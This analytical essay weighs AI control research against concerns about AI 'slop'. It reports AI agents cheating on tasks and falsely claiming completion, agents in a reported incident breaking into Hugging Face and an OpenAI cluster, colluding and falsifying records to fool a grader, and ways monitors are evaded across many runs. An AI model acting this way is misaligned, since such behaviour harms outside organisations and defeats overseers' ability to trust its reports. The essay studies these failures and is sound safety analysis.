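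His account doesn't give an overall rate. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult task, but he is not sure how far this applies elsewhere. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. On an impossible task, a model can only admit failure or hide it, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary work is worse than it looks.

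Greenblatt is one expert, and his use of the models is unusual. He often has groups of agents work unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their abilities. He expects far fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He also admits that some of what he saw may have been incompetence. But a company automating alignment research would use AI much as he does, so his experience is more relevant to Wentworth's argument than the average user's.

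He was also struck by how much better the models looked in Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes with new models. He attributes the gap partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic fitting the models too closely to its own measurements and its staff's experience of using them. He thinks commercial incentives or other biases may explain some of the rest. If a company keeps adjusting a model until its alignment scores improve, the scores may improve more than the alignment does, just as the winning output in the calculation scores higher than it should.

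The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, described it as Anthropic's best-aligned model on essentially every dimension the company could measure. Greenblatt, judging only from public documents, guessed that it was somewhat better but not hugely so. He noted that it still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after being clearly told not to.

### Asking another AI to check

One remedy is to have a second AI review the first one's work. In Greenblatt's experience this helps, and reviewers judge fairly straightforward work reasonably well. On harder work, they were sometimes misled by what the first AI had written about its results, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. When an AI set up its own reviewers, it sometimes gave them instructions that made their reviews much more lenient.

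Greenblatt found that reviewers' ratings could be surprisingly poorly correlated with real progress, partly because attempts that cheated achieved less and looked better. In the calculation, choosing the highest score can be worse than choosing at random in this case. Reviewers also seemed to judge a project less accurately if its agents had already been using regular reviews to guide their work. Greenblatt's explanation is that the agents had in effect adapted to one kind of review, and this adaptation partly carried over to another.

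Greenblatt designed prompts and checks that removed about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. This took his own judgement, and he thinks a general-purpose solution would have done worse. He also found that the models were mostly honest when he asked them directly about a flaw. Someone who knows what to ask can therefore learn a lot, but a team working on an unfamiliar problem may not know what to ask.

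Using more reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each have an error of 2 and the company averages their scores. If their errors are independent, the average has an error of about 0.6, and the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has a quality of about 2.1, almost as high as in the easy field. If all ten share half of the variance in their errors, that output's quality is only about 1.4, and adding more reviewers would barely improve it. Human reviewers share biases, and Bowkis and colleagues expect AI reviewers to share many errors too, since they may have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data.

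### When experts judge the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can do research that can't be graded by a program. They took the central questions from two papers that people had written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that new data differ from its training data. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. One of each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

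Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no help, and their first ideas resembled the original researchers'. But they abandoned good ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had set aside around 40 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work, which its reviewer called a huge leap.

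These papers were bad, but they did not look much better than they were. The agents could use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed their approach. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them.

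One of the other AI reviewing tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. It is also unclear how well the stricter AI reviewers can judge quality, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

The study supports only one part of Wentworth's argument. It shows an AI doing competent engineering and poor research, but it doesn't show a team believing that the poor research is good. However, the human reviewers had spent months answering the same questions themselves, which is about the best preparation a reviewer can have. Reviewers of a proposal for aligning superintelligence won't have that advantage, because nobody will have already solved the problem.

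The study is also small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. In its article about the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team calls them tentative and acknowledges that it is known for a particular position in the debate over whether AI will rapidly improve itself. However, the team recruited collaborators with other views and repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways. It planned to test more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

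Ordinary peer review is a less demanding test. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a machine learning paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the research. The fourth produced a paper that human and AI reviewers accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors.

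An acceptance of this kind is weak evidence of quality, even for human papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the subjective half counts as error, the reviewers' error has the same standard deviation as the papers' quality. Measured in those standard deviations, the highest-scoring of 100 papers would have a score about 3.5 above average but a quality about 1.8 above average. This rough comparison leaves out any mistakes that both committees would make.

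### When a benchmark judges the work

The same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when it had a measurement to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to build automated researchers that looked for ways to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy, inventing facts and obeying disguised harmful requests.

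For each kind of behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the existing research, propose a training method, train the small model for about half an hour and send it to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored it on three to five benchmarks (standard tests of the behaviour), and the agents could then build on one another's results. They were not allowed to use benchmark data or to have the small model copy a stronger one.

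For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen using that benchmark mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were often partial. In a set of comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 17% to 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

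This is a real success at alignment research, but Chen and colleagues chose behaviours for which good public benchmarks already existed. They also took several precautions against misleading scores. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero, and it did not count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Even in this study, when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their improvements did not carry over to other tests, and people had to design the set of tests that exposed this.

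Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. For all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, after an average of about six hours of searching. But each researcher had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues point out that the AI's figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upwards. This is the effect calculated above, though it should be small when the measurements are fairly good.

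In a more ambitious test, they had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent had used this type of audit to guide its search, so the 65% score is weaker evidence than the results on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

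A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that had to approve it. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked. The true rate may be higher, because 2.4% counts only the cases the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

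A clear measurement does not always prevent this. In a related experiment, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents found ways to do well on the mathematics and coding tasks without using the weaker model, so Anthropic kept those tasks out of the main search. Limiting how often the agents could submit answers stopped the cheating only when they were allowed around ten submissions in hundreds of hours. With any practical limit, they rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways.

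In Carlsmith's terms, Chen and colleagues studied "number go up" problems, while Kirgis and colleagues studied something closer to normal science. Opus 4.8 succeeded at the first kind of work and failed at the second, as one would expect from Wentworth's argument. Kirgis's questions may also have been harder in other ways, so checkability may not fully explain the difference. Neither study tested conceptual research, where people would dispute the marking itself.

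### Could better checking close the gap?

Carlsmith hopes that success in the parts of alignment that are easier to check will help with the rest. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on how to evaluate AI work. For instance, people who can check physics problems at difficulty levels one and two, but not three, could train an AI on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level three. Other experiments could improve tools for reading an AI's motives from its internal workings, or methods for using AIs to help people judge other AIs' work.

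He is unsure how far such help can go. He doubts that a large team of average online gig workers could judge a new string theory paper, even if they split the task into small pieces and listened to AIs debate it. But the research he has in mind is only as good as the best human experts' work, which is easier to judge than a superintelligence's.

Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the problem, because an AI that oversells its work is less useful for almost everything. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but adds that while a company can repeat a training run that fails because of a bad evaluation, it may not get a second chance if it trusts a flawed safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). Greenblatt thinks commercial pressure will fix faults that are easy to notice and measure, but is somewhat sceptical that it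 will fix others.

Bowkis and colleagues also warn that a company could reach a badly wrong conclusion from research that contains no mistakes. To use invented figures again, suppose people initially think there is a 30% chance that a new AI is scheming, and ten papers each provide evidence that halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to 0.04%. If they all depend on the same assumption about how AIs work, together they may be worth no more than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 18%. Checking each piece of evidence separately would not reveal the problem, because the mistake is in combining the pieces as if they were independent.

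Greenblatt nevertheless expects the behaviour he saw to improve rapidly. In April 2026 he thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year it would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models. He thought there was about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts are for tasks as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones.

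He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work. He calls a future dominated by this problem "Slopolis", and considers it more likely around the time that AI fully automates AI research, provided that AIs still do most of their reasoning in text people can read. A leading advocate of control therefore largely shares Wentworth's worry about slop, though he is more hopeful that people at AI companies will notice it and be able to reduce it.

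If his forecasts come true, AI will be more reliable for programming and for many kinds of experiment, but that will be little evidence of whether people can trust it on the hardest questions in alignment. Bowkis and colleagues propose two more informative tests. In one, non-experts would use AI help to judge work that an expert can mark afterwards. The other would use research problems solved too recently for the answers to be in the AI's training data. Kirgis and colleagues ran a study close to the second test, but their reviewers knew the subject so well that it could not show whether a less expert team would have believed the agents' papers.

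## Can control deal with failures that are not scheming?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Investigators found little sign that the agents were scheming, so the incident helps show whether measures designed for schemers are useful against other failures.

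### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to an internal research model, which ran with weaker safeguards than the company's products because OpenAI wanted to find out what it could do. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

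METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt helped write, reconstructs the events from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. One agent decided its task was impossible and left a request for help in an internal service the agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

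The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended flaw. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include. They tried to swap the target software for easier versions, interfere with the grader and falsify the records of their work.

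Some of the agents tried to find clues about the grader on Hugging Face, which held records of other AIs' attempts at a similar test. On 11 July they found a way into the company's systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a security alert exposed them the same day.

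METR concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave information about the grader as a reason, and it was the main reason for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. METR had an AI sort these reasons and did not check the results in detail. Early press reports, such as one in The Decoder, said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. OpenAI's account puts more weight than METR's on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the grader.

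The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it thought this was manipulative. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found at most six that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

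Anthropic's own models breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The Decoder, citing METR, also reported that Anthropic had described incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped their isolated test environments to cheat on tasks.

### Scheming, slop or overreach?

Some of what OpenAI's agents did looks like scheming. They collected passwords, took control of other machines and falsified results. About 7% of the records METR examined contained at least one falsified result, although the examples METR found were all small tests.

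However, the agents wrote about fooling an automated grader and getting past automated security checks, and only rarely and weakly about hiding anything from people. Most of them sought access to other systems to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. This is better described as overreach, in which an AI exceeds its permissions to complete an assigned task. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites a similar distinction by Samuel Hammond between an AI that merely misbehaves, as in this case, and a true rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control.

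There is fairly good evidence that most of the agents were not schemers, but some may have been. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and far more material than it could read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself played a smaller part in the attack. METR admits that it would have been hard to tell whether this model was misleading the investigators. The terms of the investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

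Some agents' aims also seem to have changed as they worked. OpenAI found that some stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and began to collect access and passwords that might be useful to the group. An AI that gathers power without a particular task in mind is closer to the schemer that control researchers worry about, even if it started with an ordinary assignment.

The incident is also related to slop, because the agents were trying to make a failed task look like a success, which is a deliberate and elaborate form of apparent-success-seeking. An AI that mainly pursues a good score has little reason to work carefully when it expects weak checks, and it may attack the checks when it expects strict ones. Stricter marking is the obvious remedy for slop, but it could encourage such attacks and so make control more necessary.

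Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify. If a model believed that the organisations' systems were part of the exercise, it misunderstood the limits of its task, and the people who set up the evaluation made a worse mistake. If it knew that the systems were real and attacked them anyway to do well, it overreached. Neither explanation requires the model to have wanted power for itself.

### Missing safeguards

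Shlegeris's equation for control covers only catastrophes that involve scheming. The others can be divided by their main cause:

P(doom and no scheming) = P(doom from overreach) + P(doom from slop) + P(doom from other causes)

The incidents suggest that control can lower the first of these terms, because a barrier can keep an agent out of a forbidden system whatever the agent's motive. The agents' motives also made little difference to Hugging Face, which had to deal with the same intrusion a schemer might have carried out.

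OpenAI already had software that read agents' written reasoning and alerted staff to misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Another of its review systems flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company ran it on records from the incident.

These are OpenAI's own estimates, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so the estimates may overstate the performance of the monitors it would have used in July.

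An alert also helps only if somebody understands it and acts. An internal team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded the service they were using to communicate, and OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it. The rebuild happened to erase the messages, but the people leading the response did not realise that agents had been using the service to talk to one another. The tests resumed within days, and the agents started messaging one another again.

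OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

This weakens Wentworth's claim that control research deals only with scheming. A company that used control methods thoroughly would probably have prevented or limited an incident that most likely involved no schemers. But Wentworth could accept this and keep his main conclusion. He expects people to die because early AI gives them a false solution to aligning superintelligence, and better barriers around OpenAI's tests would not have made that less likely.

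### What Shlegeris counts as control

In the comments on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris told Wentworth that control seems to address some threats that do not involve scheming, as special cases. The reasoning is that control researchers design for the worst case, so a safeguard that holds against an AI doing its best to defeat it should also hold against one that has only a passing reason to try.

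The Hugging Face incident complicates this. Redwood Research is optimistic about controlling schemers partly because a schemer would face difficulties such as having little chance to practise and not knowing which other AIs would join in. OpenAI's agents practised for days and shared their results. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Some crashed their own runs to learn something that might help the others.

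These agents could experiment freely because nobody was watching and most of them gave little thought to whether a person might notice. A schemer would have to be more careful, so overreaching agents may try more attacks, though they should also be easier to catch. A red team that models only a cautious schemer could miss what a large, reckless group can achieve.

Shlegeris considers getting useful research from an AI a control problem only if the AI is scheming against its users. He is keen on work on the problem whether or not the AI is scheming, but thinks the two cases need somewhat different techniques and that people should study them separately.

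This is a reasonable way to divide up a field, but Wentworth thinks disaster is most likely to come from the problem that Shlegeris leaves to others.

### AIs that only want to score well

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has gone further than Shlegeris in adapting control to AIs that aren't schemers. His *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, written two months before the Hugging Face incident, argues that the misbehaviour of current AIs increasingly resembles fitness-seeking. Fitness seekers include AIs that want a high reward on their current task, AIs that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and AIs that want the company to deploy them. An AI may also be only partly a fitness seeker and otherwise mean well.

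Mallen thinks fitness seekers are safer than schemers in several ways. They usually want things that people can easily provide, such as a good score. Each copy cares about its own task, so copies have less reason to conspire. They also tend to reveal their motives, because an AI that wants a reward now cannot behave well for years while it waits for a better opportunity.

Fitness seekers could still contribute to a catastrophe, in Mallen's view, first by doing sloppy work. A fitness seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. Much safety research is hard to check, so it could acquire what he calls an "impenetrable facade of quality". Research on making AI more capable would suffer less, because people can run experiments and see whether performance improves. AI could therefore speed up the development of more dangerous systems much more than the work of making them safe.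 Mallen also points out that AIs can produce sloppy work for other reasons, such as having had too little useful feedback on hard questions to answer them well.

The second danger is that their motives may drift. If one copy takes up an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, it may pass the goal to other copies through shared notes or memory. Mallen considers this the most plausible way for a company's internal use of AI to lead directly to a catastrophic loss of control, though he thinks it unlikely at present. The third danger is manipulation. If an AI is easily satisfied, a hostile person or another AI might bribe it with a small reward.

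He adds that much more capable fitness seekers might eventually take power themselves to make sure they get what they want. A reward-seeking AI might spend years accepting whatever its developers offered, then seize control once doing so became the most reliable way to secure its reward.

The Hugging Face incident supports some of these predictions. OpenAI lists four kinds of misalignment that contributed to it, one of which is adopting other agents' goals. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but dropped its objection after another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. The agents also reasoned openly about cheating, which fits Mallen's expectation that fitness seekers will be noticeable, although OpenAI did not notice in time.

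His expectation that copies will be selfish was less accurate. METR found that agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and that some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances. But many of these volunteers already believed they would fail, because they had seen a flag they were not supposed to have or had little of their working budget left, so they had less to lose. Later agents may not expect to fail, so it would be worth testing whether agents with a good chance of success make similar sacrifices.

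Mallen thinks control makes early fitness seekers safer, because control assumes an even more dangerous AI. He is especially hopeful about using one distrusted AI to monitor another. Two schemers might share a long-term aim and cover for each other, but a monitor that cares only about its own reward has no obvious reason to protect the AI it is watching. If the company rewards it for catching misbehaviour, it should report what it finds. The agents' loyalty to their peers in July is a reason to test this assumption before relying on it, although OpenAI had not assigned any of them to monitor the others.

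He also says that control becomes unreliable once fitness seekers are capable enough to pose a serious risk of taking over or being manipulated, and that it does not help with their sloppiness. For sloppiness he recommends other measures, starting with better marking. A fitness seeker already wants to do whatever earns a good score, so a company might need only a small amount of high-quality training to redirect it towards good research. It might even be enough to tell the AI truthfully how its work will be marked. The company could also promise the AI most of what it wants as long as it doesn't appear to misbehave, so that it has less reason to cheat and can concentrate on the work.

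All of these proposals are speculative, and the first two depend on a good way to grade the AI's work. A fitness seeker would be a very useful researcher if the company could tell which alignment proposals were correct, but if it could tell only which ones looked correct to its staff, the AI would aim to produce proposals that looked correct.

### Will today's fixes work on schemers?

Control researchers could respond to the incidents by concentrating on overreach, which is already causing harm. Speakers at the conference described in *ControlConf 2026* had warned about this response three months earlier. Most current misbehaviour does not come from scheming, so methods that work against current misbehaviour may not work in the situations that control researchers are preparing for. Aryan Bhatt argued that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if people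 could no longer rely on AIs' written reasoning, or if AIs kept learning heavily while in use.

Some of the measures that might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in depend more on the agents' motives than others. Software that reads an AI's reasoning would have worked well in July because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but a capable schemer would try to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. OpenAI's Bowen Baker told the conference that the ability to monitor AIs this way is fragile, and his team is releasing tests to track it.

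The instructions OpenAI gives its models may carry over even less to scheming models. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its model tried to compromise other systems during ExploitGym, and found that the standard instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This works by making the model behave better, so a schemer might follow the instructions during the measurement and ignore them later.

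Isolation should carry over better, since an overreaching agent and a schemer face the same barrier. But a barrier that holds against one group of agents may not hold against a more capable or more patient attacker. OpenAI had tested the barriers around its agents and thought they were sound, but the agents got through by combining several previously unknown flaws.

Asa Cooper Stickland, of Britain's AI Security Institute, also showed at the conference that an attack spread over several runs of an AI can already defeat strong monitors that look at one run at a time. OpenAI's agents divided their work among hundreds of runs, and some passed their notes to successors before their time ran out. They didn't do this to avoid monitors, but a schemer could use the same method to do so.

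Work on overreach could still teach companies a lot that applies to schemers, such as how quickly staff respond to an alert and who has the authority to stop a test. OpenAI's failures in May and July were partly of this kind. But a fall in the number of overreach incidents would not be evidence that a company could control a schemer. The number could fall because agents had stopped overreaching, while the company's defences against a determined adversary stayed the same.

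### A failure of control or of alignment?

People also disagree about how the incidents should affect priorities. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that alignment alone cannot prevent such incidents and that known control methods would have stopped the Hugging Face incident. They think additional spending on control is likely to achieve more than additional spending on alignment. In their view, companies had neglected control despite knowing useful techniques.

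OpenAI's figures help to explain why better behaviour might not be enough. Suppose that one agent in 100 would try to break out of a test, and that a hundredfold improvement reduces this to one in 10,000. In a batch of 20,000 agents, the expected number of attempts falls from 200 to two. Two agents are much less dangerous than hundreds working together, but a single agent started the message board, and another found the Hugging Face passwords and shared them with the rest. Companies that run this many agents need protection against the few that misbehave.

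Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with security specialists who see only a failure to take basic precautions. They accept that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, but say that controlling AI agents is not a solved problem and will need new methods as the agents improve. They want investment in researching those methods, turning existing ones into usable tools, and changing companies so that their staff use the tools. The last is probably the most relevant to what happened in July, since OpenAI already had monitoring but had not switched it on for these tests. They also acknowledge having been too confident that companies would take such precautions.

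Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community has mostly seen the incidents as an alignment crisis. On this view, agents will learn to reason covertly as they become more capable, alignment will get harder, and such incidents will become more common and more damaging. Barriers and monitors would then only postpone a growing problem.

There is good evidence that OpenAI's training of its agents went wrong. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which probably made the model more likely to cheat again. METR (2025) had already found that AI systems cheat on its tests even when they know users do not want them to, and called this misalignment. OpenAI is now trying to teach its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions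 from agents with no authority over them. If this succeeds, it will remove a cause of the incident, whereas monitoring would only have revealed it.

An essay in Breakthrough Journal accepts much of this account but rejects the conclusion. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, note that the agents had learned to cheat in training and that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards. They consider misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply it both to AIs that follow instructions and to AIs that don't. They add that people disagree about what an AI should want. That is a fair criticism of some uses of the word. But we don't need a theory of human values to see that OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, and many of the agents recognised this.

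The two main positions can both be right about what happened in July. Misaligned agents attempted the break-in, and poor control allowed it to succeed. The positions differ about the future, particularly whether control can keep up with agents that are getting better at hacking and possibly at concealment. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic because the rogue behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

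METR's findings make this less reassuring. The agents rarely tried to hide from people, so the incident is weak evidence of how well they could have done so. When they tried to deceive a grader, they developed a working method of falsifying their records within about a day. An agent that tried to deceive its overseers might leave a much less obvious trail.

### Blocking harm and getting the right answer

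Both sides of this argument are discussing agents that do something their developers would want to stop. An AI that produces slop may not do anything like that. It can stay within its permissions, report its reasoning honestly and still give the company a wrong answer, and a monitor that checks for forbidden actions would not flag it.

Control does include measures that inspect an AI's work as well as its actions, and these can catch some honest mistakes. But they work differently against a schemer. Suppose that an AI sabotages 20 pieces of research and that the company has a 10% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is

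1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Catching one case can be enough to defeat a schemer, because if the company recognises it as sabotage, it can stop trusting the AI and re-examine everything the AI has done. To deal with slop, the company has to catch nearly every case. Suppose an honest AI makes 20 serious mistakes and the company has the same 10% chance of finding each. It will find two on average. Since even good researchers make mistakes, the company will probably correct those two and go on using the results that contain the other 18.

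The benefit of stopping sabotage also depends on how common it is. If 40 out of 100 research results contain a serious flaw and scheming accounts for five of them, a control measure that catches four of those five, and none of the honest mistakes, leaves 96 results, 36 of them flawed. The share of flawed results falls only from 40% to 37.5%. If scheming instead accounted for 35 of the 40 and the measure caught 28 of those, the share would fall to about 17%. Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about which case is more realistic.

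Control can also protect the checking process. The July incident shows that agents may try to tamper with graders and falsify records, and a company that prevents this will at least know that its tests ran as intended. This matters for alignment research, where tampering could make a useless method look successful. But even without tampering, a test can measure the wrong thing, and a grader can score a persuasive answer above a correct one.

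If every proposal the AI produces for aligning superintelligence is wrong, a perfect filter would reject them all. The company would then know it had no solution, which is much safer than believing in a false one, but somebody would still have to find one that works.

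## Does control encourage developers to deploy dangerous systems?

A safeguard that makes a dangerous AI less likely to cause harm also gives a company a reason to use that AI more. Critics of control worry that a company might deploy a model it would otherwise have withheld, or keep using a model after catching it scheming. They also worry that a company might use controlled AIs to reach superintelligence sooner, which would leave less time to learn how to make it safe.

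Advocates of control accept that it is partly meant to make such AIs usable, so the dispute is over how much control would change what companies do.

### How safer use can raise the total risk

Risk compensation is taking more risk because a safety measure makes an activity seem safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known in 1975, when he argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Some later studies found little or no such effect.

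Suppose that each use of an AI carries a small risk of catastrophe, and that control divides this risk by k. If the company then uses the AI m times as much,

new total risk ≈ (m ÷ k) × old total risk

If control cuts the risk per use to a fifth and the company then uses the AI eight times as much, the total risk is 1.6 times what it was. If use stays the same, the total risk falls to a fifth. The total rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the risk per use falls. More use could mean more tasks, wider access to the company's systems, or a more capable model.

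Similar arithmetic applies to the decision to deploy a model at all. Let q be the chance that the company would deploy the model without control, and suppose that it will certainly deploy it with control. If uncontrolled deployment carries a risk R, the expected risk is qR without control and R/k with it. Control therefore increases the expected risk if q is less than 1/k. If k is 5, control doubles the expected risk when q is 10% and cuts it by more than three quarters when q is 90%.

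This leaves out the risk that a rival deploys something similar while the company holds back. It also assumes the company knows k. Suppose the company believes control divides the risk by ten, when control only halves it. If it then uses the AI five times as much, it will expect half the original risk but face 2.5 times the original risk.

### What race models predict

A company can only become less careful if it was careful before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains this with a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competing companies trade safety against performance. If the companies are cautious and keep their systems well below the performance they could reach, a small improvement in safety may tempt them to take more risk to beat their rivals, which can completely cancel the improvement. If they care little about safety and already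 push performance as far as is practical, they can't easily take more risk, so safer methods make everyone safer.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper by Eoghan Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe on races between states, similarly concludes that risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making the riskiest technologies safer when competitors are not deploying them.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, so its size cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy a system. If real companies behave like this, control can't make them less careful, because fear of a catastrophe wasn't holding them back.

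Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates a partial offset. In the model, three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that advances faster is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have at stake. At the start, each devotes 50% of its computing power to capabilities research and 5% to safety. The dangerous period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario, not as estimates.

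If safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive and the companies do not change their pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 63%. But the companies respond by raising spending on capability research to 61%, which brings the chance back up to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

Converting each probability P into a cumulative hazard H, where P = 1 − e^(−H), puts these results in terms of k and m. The better safety research divides the hazard by about 1.4, and the faster race multiplies it by about 1.09, so the benefit is still clearly larger than the harm. However, Gan models safety knowledge that continues to protect later and stronger systems, whereas control stops working once AIs become capable enough.

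Safety measures can backfire in a different model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of a disaster, which would end both companies' profits, depends on the most advanced technology either has reached. Fudenberg and Koh show that making the technology more dangerous lowers the upper limit on how far the companies will go, so making it safer raises that limit.

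In one of their examples, the hazard at technology level t is λ₀e^(κt), where λ₀ is the hazard at the start and κ is how fast it grows. When the companies are level, each can increase its profits at a proportional rate g by advancing further. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they will both have stopped by the time the hazard reaches g. The cumulative hazard up to that limit is

H = (g − λ₀) ÷ κ

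A safety measure that lowers λ₀ at every level of technology increases H. The companies continue until the danger reaches the level at which they would have stopped without the measure, and they take more risk on the way there.

The table uses values from Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations (g = 0.8, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2) and adds control that divides the hazard by five. In the last two rows, control stops working at level 5 and the hazard jumps back to what it would be without control.

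| Situation | Level at which the companies stop | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.5 | 78% |
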